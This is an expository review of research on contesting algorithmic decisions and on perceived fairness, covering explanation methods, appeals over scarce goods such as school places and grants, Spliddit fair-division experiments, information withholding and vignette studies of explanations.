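The Anchors method looks for conditions that nearly guarantee the model's decision for similar people. For the applicant with a score of 0.55, the condition is a score between 0.25 and 0.75. A loan officer who knows that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan can see that the model wrongly approves some people in that range, but the applicant is not one of them. If the officer's rule did cover the applicant's case, the applicant could cite it without the anchor.

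All three methods therefore show at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the person, and they show this only if the common-sense rule is right. The rule can fail because similar people sometimes deserve different answers, as when one loan applicant is 17 and another is 18. Most models make some mistakes near almost anyone, so a lender can admit such an error and still defend the decision.

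### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues rank what a person might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| What the person can show | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about the person (normative contestability) | Overruling evidence that the model left out |
| The decision is wrong given the facts the model is meant to use (epistemic contestability) | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
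| A similar person gets a wrong decision | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule |
| An estimate for a similar person is inaccurate | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule |

Lena's case can illustrate each of the three kinds of evidence in the top two rows.

The first ground is disagreement among models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the city repeats the training with different choices and gets 100 models that predict equally well. Lena would be paid under 35 of them and refused under the other 65. If paying her is correct, 65 models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, 35 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general, that chance is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares. The city should draw the models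 at random and without looking at Lena's file, so that it cannot select ones that match its decision.

The models' disagreement shows that Lena's result depended partly on luck, but the 65 models that produced a refusal may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the grounds for reversal. It seems a better reason for human review than for reversal, unless the models divide almost evenly.

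Wrong data can make a more decisive case. Suppose Lena's file records that she owes two months' rent when she owes four. She needs to prove the debt and show that the error matters, since some corrections, such as fixing a misspelt name, would not change the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose giving people "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. Lena enters four months and the estimate rises to 57%. The city could reply that the model is unreliable, but then it would have to explain why it uses the model at all.

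Now suppose the file was right and 42% is the true risk for households with Lena's recorded circumstances. But her landlord has given her notice to leave because he is selling the building, and the form had no question about that. If the notice raises her risk to 90%, it is overruling evidence, a further fact that would reverse the decision if the city considered it. The argument for considering it rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use additional facts. This holds at a threshold of 50%, where both kinds of mistake count equally. At other thresholds, extra facts can increase the number of mistakes even as they reduce the total harm.

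Overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to proving a decision normatively wrong, because nobody can yet observe the outcome, such as whether Lena will lose her home. Relying on it also means more work for Lena. The city has no model that includes eviction notices, so she has to persuade an official that hers matters. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, a position paper, proposes systems that could assess the grounds people offer. For now, Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to negotiate over those grounds.

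### From a suspicion to an appeal

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke its decision. They require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Explanations are more useful by this standard than the example of the invented lender suggests.

One of their examples is a vegan named Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that his rating would have been low if he ate meat. This makes sense in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can see from the explanation that his thalassaemia is the missing fact to bring to the hospital, although the explanation does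 not prove the rating wrong.

Explanations can also reveal discrimination. If an explanation shows that an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has grounds to complain even if she was a weak candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections out of their analysis, so their account is compatible with this one. Other cases need more proof. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Someone in his position would need to show that a better test result would have led to an interview, that the illness caused the poor result, and that the illness had little bearing on the work.

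People contesting a decision may not get the right explanation, because many counterfactuals are true of any decision and an organisation can choose to disclose the harmless ones. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but accepted as a white man, so someone looking for discrimination must test combinations of traits as well as single ones. Checking them all quickly becomes impractical, since three traits with one alternative each give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote would let people choose their own queries, with a case worker to help them decide what to ask. Queries would have to be limited, because too many could expose private information or allow somebody to reconstruct the model. For simple data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the much easier step of showing people their records and asking whether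 they are correct.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a set of "evidentiary rights" based on similar ideas. These would let people verify their data, compare their treatment with that of others and test the system. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. In a hypothetical example, an employer's software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She could use this result to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that ought not to matter moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the pass mark.

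Maria's test resembles the loan request of 1,344, but it gives her a better argument. The borrower could show only that one of two decisions was wrong, whereas Maria can show that the software probably penalised her for her age. She can object to that treatment regardless of which score better predicts her performance.

Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, people who obtained at least partial evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. People who obtained evidence succeeded about equally often whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four people who had received a detailed explanation but obtained no evidence lost.

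These cases show that a person can receive a full explanation and still be unable to check whether it is true. The figures do not show that access causes people to win, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. In addition, one researcher coded every case, and the paper gives the number of resolved cases without access as 11 in one place and 13 in another.

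### Narrow and broad contestability

Huang and Grote deliberately define contestation narrowly, as one person's challenge to one past decision. They treat whether an organisation should use a model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Experts can judge a model's reliability across a population from its track record, but a person contesting a decision needs to know about their own case.

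Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) take a much broader view in *Contestable AI by Design*. They want systems to be open to human intervention from early development onwards, to protect against unjust and illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones. Alfrink's (2022) poster summarising the framework lists five features of such a system: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request intervention, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise it. An earlier poster by Alfrink adds continuing duties, such as monitoring for bias and learning from corrections and appeals.

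On this view, Lena could challenge the 50% threshold or the decision to leave eviction notices off the form. To do so, she would need an explanation of the choices designers made before she applied, including why they selected one data source over another and whom that choice might harm. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) calls such explanations process-centric. An explanation of her 42% would not include this information.

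The narrow definition is easier to apply in an appeal, because a panel can compare a file with a rent statement in an afternoon. But it is incomplete. If the city's form systematically misses one kind of need, hundreds of people may each have to discover the problem and bring their own evidence, and the decisions of those who never appeal go uncorrected.

### When there are only forty grants

So far the city has paid everyone above a fixed threshold. Now suppose it can afford only forty grants and gives them to the households with the highest estimated risk. The cutoff becomes the fortieth-highest score, say 61%. Lena corrects the arrears figure in her record and her estimate rises to 57%, but she still gets no grant. Letting her see how changes to her data would affect her score is of little use unless the city also tells her the cutoff.

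The mistake that kept Lena from getting the grant may be in another household's file. Suppose her correct score is 60%, which puts her forty-first, and the household in fortieth place is there only because a clerk entered its arrears twice. All the city's data about Lena is accurate, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. She would need to compare her case with the other household's, which raises the privacy problem that school-choice researchers have studied.

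In England, an independent panel must uphold a school admission appeal if the school broke or misapplied the admission rules and the child would otherwise have had a place (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026, *School Choice with Appeals*). In the paper's model, a family proves this by showing that the school admitted a child with lower priority. This comparison is hard to make for a family that sees only its own result.

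English school appeal panels also hear a kind of overruling evidence. If the school followed its rules, the panel weighs the family's reasons against the harm of admitting another pupil, and a successful appeal adds a place without removing anyone. Cerrone and colleagues asked 94 panel members about a boy with a life-threatening heart defect who lived 25 metres too far away and wanted the school because it was near a hospital. Twenty-two thought his appeal likely to succeed, 8 thought it unlikely and 46 found it hard to say. For an appeal based on a breach of the admission rules, 33 thought success likely and 5 thought it unlikely. Only seven local authorities circulated the survey, so it may not represent panels elsewhere. Still, success rates for secondary-school appeals in 2024/25 ranged from zero in some areas to 39 of 41 in Sunderland, which suggests that panels weigh reasons very differently.

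In Northern Ireland, a panel can uphold an appeal only if the school misapplied its criteria and the child would otherwise have been admitted. This rule is more predictable, but the boy with the heart defect would have no grounds for appeal.

Evidence that could overrule a score is harder to handle fairly when a panel cannot add places. Lena's eviction notice might move her above a household that also received one but did not know to mention it. If the city ought to consider all the evidence about Lena, it ought to do the same for the people she would displace. The fair response may be to ask about eviction notices on everyone's form, which would change the rule as well as her score.

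Disagreement among models creates a similar problem. Each of the 100 models would produce its own list of forty households, so sixty households might each be able to show that they were on some of the lists, and the city could not pay them all. Jain and colleagues proposed a weighted lottery for this situation, and a lottery may be better than sixty appeals.

Recourse also becomes less reliable. Suppose a college has two places, and four applicants score 80, 70, 65 and 60. It tells the two it rejects that a score of 70 would have got them in. Both study until they reach 72, and all four apply again. Only one of the two gets in, and the applicant with 70, whose score was enough the first time, is rejected. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a method that predicts how the cutoff will move and sets targets accordingly. In tests on six datasets, this advice was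 considerably more likely to work than advice to aim for the old cutoff. Giving each person an individual target could raise success further, but would require more effort from applicants. Better advice does not increase the number of places, so the college would still reject two of the four applicants.

Some complaints about scarcity don't involve an error in any individual case. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) studied selection of only the highest-ranked people when two groups have different average scores. In their model, the relative disparity between the groups is proportional to exp(*t* · *ρ* · Δ), where *t* is the cutoff that scarcity imposes, *ρ* is how accurately the scores rank people, and Δ is the underlying gap. If the exponential term is 1.5, doubling *t* raises it to 2.25. They checked the pattern with simulations and with data from Canadian child welfare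 and American cancer care, and concluded that removing bias from the scores cannot solve the problem alone. Correcting files one at a time makes the ranking more accurate, so by this formula it could widen the disparity.

A household that misses out may therefore be objecting to quite different things, and each requires its own evidence.

| Complaint | What the household needs to know | Who could put it right |
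|---|---|---|
| My score is wrong | Its own record, what-if results and the cutoff | A caseworker or appeal panel |
| Someone ahead of me has the wrong score | Other households' records, or an auditor's findings | An auditor, or a panel that can demand files |
| The ranking rule is wrong | The reasons for the rule and its effects on different groups | The agency, or a court if the rule is unlawful |
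| There are too few grants | How many eligible households go without | Whoever sets the budget |

Individual appeals usually deal with the first complaint. English school appeal panels can also find admission rules unlawful and add a place, but they still work within limits on supply. The law generally caps infant classes at 30 pupils per teacher, and only 9.7% of the infant-class appeals that panels heard in 2024/25 succeeded, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes.

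People could raise the other complaints through the broader approach of Alfrink and colleagues, provided that somebody with authority over the rule or the budget has to respond. The city could record why people appeal and revise its form if many of them bring eviction notices. But if ninety households have a risk above 50% and there is only enough money to help forty, fifty will get no help even if every score is right.

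## Laboratory experiments with real divisions

People can have every means of checking and contesting an allocation and still think it unfair. To find out what shapes that judgment, researchers have asked people to divide things they would actually eat, do or be paid for. Two of the main studies used Spliddit, a free website where groups can split rent, chores, goods or credit for joint work. Computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built it to give the public easy access to fair-division algorithms.

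### An algorithm or a conversation

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, began with 55 people in 20 groups. Each group used Spliddit to divide either rent, chores, snacks, or credit for a guessing game. The rent and chores were imaginary, but the snacks were real, and the groups that divided credit shared $10 in the same proportions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated both their own share and the group's result at about 5, or "somewhat fair". However, 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result that low.

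Spliddit is designed to give people what they value most, so one person may get three items and another only one. About two-thirds of participants thought an even spread of items, money or tasks was essential to fairness, and some objected to uneven results that favoured them. The forms also caused problems. For chores, Spliddit uses one chore as a baseline, and users enter how many times they would do another chore instead. Two people who dislike dusting equally may say they would rather cook ten times and twice, and that difference can change everybody's chores. Some participants adjusted their answers to get what they wanted, to help someone else or to avoid competition, but the algorithm treats all answers as honest measurements.

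In the second study, 103 people had to prepare a kitchen for an imaginary party. The chores were real and included washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor and sorting academic papers scattered over a table. Sixteen groups entered their preferences privately into Spliddit, and 17 had ten minutes to talk. People who talked rated the fairness of their own share at 6 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who used Spliddit. The difference was larger for the group's division as a whole. Doing the chores did not change the ratings.

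People who had talked often considered a share fair because the person who received it had agreed to it. One participant who "got the short end of the stick" blamed nobody because they had volunteered. Groups could also choose their own standard of fairness. One group gave each person a long chore and a short one, while many assigned chores by skill. For example, a participant who had worked in kitchens squeezed the lemons.

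People who described themselves as influential in groups rated the overall division much fairer after a discussion than after using Spliddit, while those with little influence rated the two about the same. The evidence for this difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05). One participant who had taken the lead admitted that this got them first pick of the chores. In the first study, a quarter of participants valued Spliddit because it spared them an awkward conversation. People who knew more about programming thought, if anything, worse of the algorithm, although Lee and Baykal had expected the opposite.

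Members of groups that talked could learn what the others wanted, give reasons, choose a rule and refuse a chore. Spliddit's users could do none of these things, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. The 2019 experiment added some of these options to Spliddit in stages.

### Seventy-one people and their snacks

Lee and colleagues had 71 people in 23 groups divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each and keep their shares. The groups had two to seven members, with one and a half to two items per person. Each person spread 1,000 points over the items. A person's total was the number of points they had given to the items they received, and Spliddit chose the division with the highest product of these totals, the same rule that gave housemate A the desk. Every group then went through three phases in the same order.

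1. Baseline. Participants entered their points privately, saw who had received what and filled in a survey.
2. Transparency. A step-by-step diagram explained the algorithm's rule, which provided standards clarity. A table then showed how many points each person had given each item, who had received it and everyone's total, which provided outcome explanation. Participants filled in the same survey again.
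3. Outcome control. Each person could try out other divisions on a screen that updated the totals. The group then discussed the result, changed it if they wished and filled in the survey a third time.

The survey asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that their own share was fair and that the group's result was fair. Lee and colleagues sorted participants into two subgroups by their baseline answers, counting a 6 or 7 as satisfied. In the table below, the averages for everyone weight the two subgroups by size.

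| Rating | People | Baseline | After transparency | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, satisfied at baseline | 44 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, less satisfied at baseline | 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share, everyone | 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result, satisfied at baseline | 28 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, less satisfied at baseline | 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
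| Group's result, everyone | 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

Transparency hardly changed the overall averages because it lowered ratings among people who had been satisfied and raised them among those who had not. Outcome control raised every rating above its level in the previous survey, but people who had initially been satisfied only regained what they had lost. The whole improvement over the baseline came from people who had been less satisfied.

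The opposite movements after transparency may partly reflect regression to the mean. People who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one when asked again, even if nothing has changed, and those who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one. Grouping people by their first answer therefore produces some movement in both directions. This effect does not explain why the satisfied group recovered in the third phase, or why the overall average rose.

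The finding about standards clarity is weaker than the table might suggest, because participants were not surveyed between seeing the diagram and seeing the table of points. The finding rests on interviews, in which participants said that the diagram alone did not make them trust the algorithm or see its results as fair, though it helped them understand the table of points afterwards. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a study by René Kizilcec in which an algorithm adjusted grades that students had given one another. Explaining how the algorithm worked increased trust, but showing students the original grades and the adjustments lowered trust among those whose grades were worse than they expected.

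### What people read into the points

Seeing everyone's points corrected some wrong guesses. One participant received so much that she wondered whether the other person had given it all to her because she was a woman, until she saw that he wanted only a few specific items. Others felt sorry for someone who received unappealing snacks, then learned that this person had asked for them.

Other participants found new reasons to object in the same table. Thirty thought uneven totals were unfair. Fifteen had received their first choice and assumed everyone else had too, until they saw from the table that this was not so. Lee and colleagues warn that these counts come from a small study and do not show how common each reaction would be elsewhere.

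The totals probably did not deserve this much attention. Suppose Priya and Karl share chocolate, crisps and lemonade, and both like chocolate best. Priya gives them 400, 300 and 300 points, while Karl gives them 800, 100 and 100. Giving Karl the chocolate and Priya the rest produces the highest product, 600 × 800. The screen shows 600 for Priya and 800 for Karl, which looks unequal, but Karl's higher total may only mean that he put most of his points on one item. If he had entered the same numbers as Priya, the rule would not have favoured either of them for the chocolate. Priya has a better complaint about how Karl's allocation of points affected the result than about the gap between their totals. Several participants lowered their ratings because they noticed that people had used the points differently.

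Eight people disagreed with the rule itself. One of them, who wanted the totals to be as close together as possible, read about the highest product without objecting and objected only after he saw how uneven a division it could produce. An agency that consults applicants about a rule might therefore get more useful answers if it also shows them some of its results.

The table also changed whom people blamed. Forty-two participants came to see the outcome as partly the result of their own points, which made their share seem fairer to them. Twelve said that any unsatisfactory result was the participants' fault, not the algorithm's. They were partly right, since the algorithm only processed the numbers they gave it. But Lee and Baykal had already found that people struggle to turn their preferences into numbers, and whoever designs the form shares responsibility for that. Lee and colleagues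 suspect that their own display strengthened the shift in blame, because it showed everyone's numbers but not the algorithm.

### Why control raised the ratings

Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. People in the other groups also rated it fairer after having the chance to change it. Seventeen participants said trying alternatives had shown them the limits of what was possible. For example, one woman with a low total moved items around and found no arrangement she thought was better.

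Many more mentioned the conversation. Forty-five said it had helped them understand what others wanted, and 26 valued having the others acknowledge them. One group learned that a member wanted a particular item for her flight, a reason she could not express in points. Another participant turned down two items offered to her as compensation but thought the result fairer because of the offer.

Between the second and third surveys, people had a discussion, tried alternatives on the screen and had the power to change the result, so the experiment cannot show which of these they responded to. Researchers could separate them by letting some groups talk without changing anything and others make changes without talking. The discussion plausibly caused much of the rise, since in an older psychology experiment with undergraduates, influence over a hearing made the procedure seem fairer whether or not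 the decision was binding.

The design also leaves other explanations open. No comparison group answered the survey three times without the new features, so familiarity or goodwill towards the other members may have raised the last ratings. Control always came after transparency, and it might have had a different effect on people who had never seen the table. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022), in *Hide, Not Seek*, suggest that the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value things more when they have helped to make them, may have contributed. That explanation fits the five groups that changed their division better than the 18 that kept the algorithm's result, unless approving a result feels like helping to make it.

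The stakes were also very low. Learning that no better arrangement exists may help someone accept losing a $5 chocolate bar, but it would probably be less comforting to a family passed over for a flat. The groups had no outside authority over them and were small enough to sit around a screen, whereas two hundred housing applicants cannot bargain in one room. The experiment gives fairly good reason to doubt that explanation alone makes a result seem fairer. It gives weaker support for outcome control itself, and very little for the idea that an individual appeal would have the same effect as a group discussion.

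### Scores that discourage objections

Discussion worked less well when people deferred to the numbers. Eleven participants found it hard to go against the displayed totals, and seven found it hard to say they were dissatisfied when their totals or points suggested they should be content. In one group, someone who had received a single item wanted to give it to a person who valued it more. Both agreed until a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The intended recipient then became uncomfortable, and the group left the division as it was.

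Lee and colleagues call this a binding effect. The group treated the totals as a reason to stop a voluntary gift, even though the totals could not include any satisfaction the giver might have got from being generous. Another participant did not get what she wanted but kept quiet, because everyone could see from her points that she had received her second choice.

Lee and colleagues suggest testing whether less exact displays, such as circles of different sizes, would make people less likely to defer to small differences. Such displays might suit a group sharing snacks, but a housing applicant who wants to challenge her place on a list needs the exact score, because a small difference may decide whether she gets a flat.

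### Hiding part of the result

Lee and colleagues foresaw a less honest response to their findings. Because transparency can make people who receive less think a division is unfair, designers may decide to show those people less information. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) studies withholding information as a deliberate method of fair division. It defines a division as envy-free up to *k* hidden goods if hiding at most *k* items would leave nobody preferring what they can see of another person's share to their own. In tests on preference data, existing algorithms usually needed to hide only a few items.

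Suppose Sam, Rosa and Tom share some groceries. Sam values his own share at 50, Tom's at 45 and Rosa's at 70 (40 for her coffee and 30 for her biscuits). If Sam can see everything, he envies Rosa. If the organiser hides the coffee, Rosa's share looks worth only 30 to him, and his own appears to be the best.

To test whether this works on people, Hosseini and colleagues recruited 360 online workers to play pirates dividing treasure. Each worker saw 12 divisions and could keep their chest or swap it for another pirate's. They earned 50 cents, plus another 50 if the treasure they collected was worth at least $2,000 in the game. The other pirates were imaginary, so nobody lost anything when a worker swapped.

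One group of 120 workers saw divisions in which up to two items were hidden. Two other groups of 120 saw every item, in divisions where a pirate who envied another's chest would stop envying it if one item were removed. For one of these groups, removing the same item had to end everyone's envy of that chest. The other group's divisions met a looser standard, under which the item could differ for each envious pirate. The table shows the first group's swap rate as a multiple of the rate in each of the other groups.

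| Divisions compared | Relative to full view, stricter standard | Relative to full view, looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Another chest was worth more | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The worker's own chest was worth most | 4.54 | 0.51 (no clear difference) |

The top row exaggerates the effect of hiding because the three groups saw different divisions. Some of the first group's divisions had no hidden items and already gave the worker the best chest. The middle row is more informative because it covers only cases in which the worker would have gained by swapping. Workers swapped about a third as often then when items were hidden, so more of them kept a worse chest. The bottom row shows that hiding could also make people suspicious without cause. When items were hidden, workers who had the best chest were more likely to give it up than those who could see everything under the stricter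 standard, although few in either group did. Workers also took longer to decide and found the questions harder when items were hidden.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information makes divisions seem fairer. But a worker who cannot tell which chest holds the missing diamond has a good reason to keep their own, even if they think the division is unfair. One wrote that keeping it was the "safest bet". Envy is also only part of what people mean by fairness. One worker who could see everything wrote that in real life they would not swap, because it would be unfair to the other person. Hosseini and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which people bargaining over goods put equality first and considered envy only when equality and efficiency did not decide the division.

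Researchers disagree about how to measure these judgments. The Spliddit surveys asked people directly whether their share was fair. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) avoids that question because people may understand "fair" differently. In that study, 150 online workers judged their shares under five conditions that varied what they knew about other people's shares and preferences. In some conditions, the study counted a decision to swap as envy, as in the pirate game.

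The result of the pirate game may also depend on uncertainty about the total supply. The researchers told workers that missing items might be in another chest or lost at sea, although the pirates always held all of them. If Sam knows that nothing has been lost, he can work out that somebody has a better share than his, because Rosa's share is worth 70 to him with the coffee and Tom's would be worth 85 with it. Hiding the coffee then only conceals which of them he has reason to envy.

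Hiding part of an allocation is sometimes acceptable. Housemates may agree in advance not to compare everything, and the workers in the pirate game knew that items might be missing. A housing agency has good reason not to tell one family about another's illness. But when the coffee is hidden from Sam, he gains only contentment and loses the evidence he would need to complain. The Spliddit groups used that kind of evidence to identify who had done worst and look for ways to help. Hiding facts because they would cause envy keeps them from the people with the strongest reason to object.

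One way to judge a case is to ask whether hiding would still work after the organiser explained it. Sam might accept that he cannot see Rosa's groceries because she wants privacy, but he would probably be angry to learn that the organiser hid the coffee to stop him envying her.

More information can also reduce envy. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018), Kyropoulou and colleagues measured envy by calculating whether each subject valued someone else's piece more than their own. Envy fell after subjects learned their opponents' preferences. Unlike the swaps in the pirate game, this measure does not depend on what people can see, so the divisions themselves had changed. However, the informed rounds came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

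### Using disclosure to check a school place

Experiments on school admissions have tested whether people can make use of what an authority discloses. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* (Hakimov and Raghavan, 2025) distinguishes two doubts an applicant may have: whether the authority computed her place correctly (the verifiability problem) and whether it used the promised procedure at all (the transparency problem).

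Published cutoffs let an applicant check the computation against her own scores. Another solution is to ask for preferences one school at a time, so that applicants learn from what happens at each stage. A corrupt authority could announce false cutoffs, but Hakimov and Raghavan prove that if it must use both cutoffs and the staged procedure, applicants can detect false information or a switch of mechanism.

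They then tested these ideas in the laboratory with deferred acceptance. According to Hakimov, the experiment compared several ways of running the mechanism by how well participants could use the feedback to verify their own places. The results strongly supported the proposed solutions. An authority cannot improve this measure with a reassuring message, as it could a fairness rating, but the measure covers only whether the authority followed its rule.

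The timing of information can matter as much as its content. School authorities that break ties by lottery usually tell families their lottery numbers only after the families have ranked the schools. If a form has room for three schools, a family with a poor number may waste all three choices on popular schools. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) recommends revealing the numbers first so that families can make more informed choices, and reports supporting laboratory results.

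Advice can also be more useful than an account of the rules. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, had 235 people apply for places at imaginary universities and paid them more for getting into better ones. Some used deferred acceptance and others immediate acceptance. They received the rules, advice on how to rank the universities, or both. Under deferred acceptance, people can safely rank universities in their true order of preference, but many of those who knew only the rules did not. As a result, only about 30% of the matchings were stable. With only the advice, all the matchings were stable, and with both, 87.5% were.

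Participants did not rate deferred acceptance as fairer than immediate acceptance, even though deferred acceptance protects applicants from losing a place to somebody with lower priority. Under immediate acceptance, advice about strategy made the outcomes seem fairer but did not lead more people to use the best strategy. The Spliddit groups that changed nothing also gave higher ratings, but they had been able to change the result. An authority could publish tips to make a system seem fairer while it still favours families who know how to apply strategically.

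Most of these experiments recruited students or online workers, so it matters whether parents behave similarly. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory school-choice experiment with parents as subjects. Parents and students misreported their preferences at similar rates under all three mechanisms tested, though students made more obvious errors. This supports using students to study how people rank schools, but it does not show that students judge fairness as parents would after a school has rejected their child. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Opaque Admissions* entry, researchers plan a study from October 2026 to October 2027 of how applicants rank university programmes when they do not know how the system will process their lists.

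## Vignette experiments and surveys on perceived fairness

Because researchers cannot give out school places or loans at random to study perceived fairness, they usually write a short description of a decision, called a vignette, change a few details between versions and ask people to rate it. They assign the versions at random, so a clear difference in the ratings should come from the details that changed. Researchers can use the ratings to learn which features of a procedure people respond to, but the ratings measure only perceived procedural fairness. Most vignettes describe a decision about one person, such as whether to approve a loan, and only a few describe the division of something scarce.

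### Explanations and the right to object

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. In one of their cases, a computer denies a driver named Sarah the cheapest car insurance. Others concern loans, promotions and frozen bank accounts. They compared four styles of explanation, which in Sarah's case would work as follows:

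1. Input influence lists how much each fact about Sarah counted for or against her.
2. Sensitivity gives her a counterfactual for each fact, such as how much less she would have to drive at night.
3. A case-based explanation describes the most similar past customer, Claire, who went on to have an accident.
4. A demographic explanation gives statistics for people of her age, sex or occupation.

In the main online study, 325 people each judged 12 cases with one style of explanation throughout, or with none. Style made little difference. Ratings of whether the process was fair varied only for loans, where the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Another 65 people then saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. These ratings differed clearly, and case-based explanations were rated lowest. A participant in an earlier laboratory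 session had objected that one employee's poor performance did not mean a similar employee would perform badly.

A housing applicant usually gets one letter from one agency, whereas someone shopping for a loan may well compare explanations from several lenders. The style of explanation therefore probably matters less to the housing applicant than whether the letter contains information she can use.

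Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations together with two other safeguards. They asked 267 people to read a scenario in which a bank rejects Kim's online loan application. The scenario's 24 versions differed in whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked decisions the algorithm was unsure of, whether and how Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants rated informational fairness (the quality of what the bank told Kim) and procedural fairness, both from −3 to 3.

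Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for 22% of their variation, setting aside variation due to the other factors. Contestability raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of their variation on the same basis. Neither effect was larger for a house than for a holiday. The employee's check had no detectable effect on procedural fairness ratings. Procedural fairness predicted people's overall judgment more strongly than informational fairness did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27).

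The effect of contestability was partly built into the questionnaire, because one of its seven questions on procedural fairness was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, and answers to that question changed most. Ratings of Kim's voice also rose, from −1.84 with no right to contest to −0.81 if Kim could object and add information, and to −0.65 if Kim could ask for a new human decision. All three ratings are negative, so even people who read that Kim could appeal thought, on the whole, that Kim had little say.

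The result supports letting people contest decisions like this one. But Kim's appeal would not take a loan away from anyone else, so the result is weaker evidence of how people would judge appeals over scarce goods such as flats.

An explanation can also improve people's opinion of a questionable procedure. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, asked online workers about hypothetical hiring algorithms. Workers who learned both the outcomes and how an algorithm made its decisions rated it fairer than those who learned only the outcomes, even when gender was one of the main features it used.

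The workers did care about how the algorithms treated different groups. Juijn's (2023) thesis on the same experiment reports that ratings fell when the algorithm selected some groups more often than others, or wrongly rejected some more often. In another hiring experiment, described by Northeastern University, people viewed the process more favorably when they learned that the algorithm was "blind" to gender, race or age. The two findings are compatible, since someone may prefer an algorithm that ignores gender and still think better of one that uses it after reading how it works.

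### Winning and losing

In the studies by Binns and colleagues, people who thought a process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.48 in an earlier analysis of 45 studies of justice in workplaces and other institutions. This doesn't show that one judgment caused the other, and every case in the studies described a bad outcome for an imaginary person.

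Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID and received a pass or a fail, which the researchers had drawn at random, as they explained afterwards. The workers also saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version the rates were about 6% for every group. In the other they were 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, with similar gaps by age and race.

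Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41. Four features of the procedure mattered much less, together explaining less than 1% of the variation in ratings: how much the site published about the algorithm, who designed it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. However, unequal error rates lowered the rating more when the site published more about the algorithm.

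This preference for procedures that favour the person judging them is called outcome favourability bias, and it makes satisfaction surveys hard to interpret. Suppose a housing agency has forty flats for two hundred households one year and eighty flats the next. If its applicants reacted as the Mechanical Turk workers did, its average fairness rating would rise by about 0.2 points even though the procedure had not changed. An agency can reduce the problem by comparing ratings from year to year separately for successful and unsuccessful applicants.

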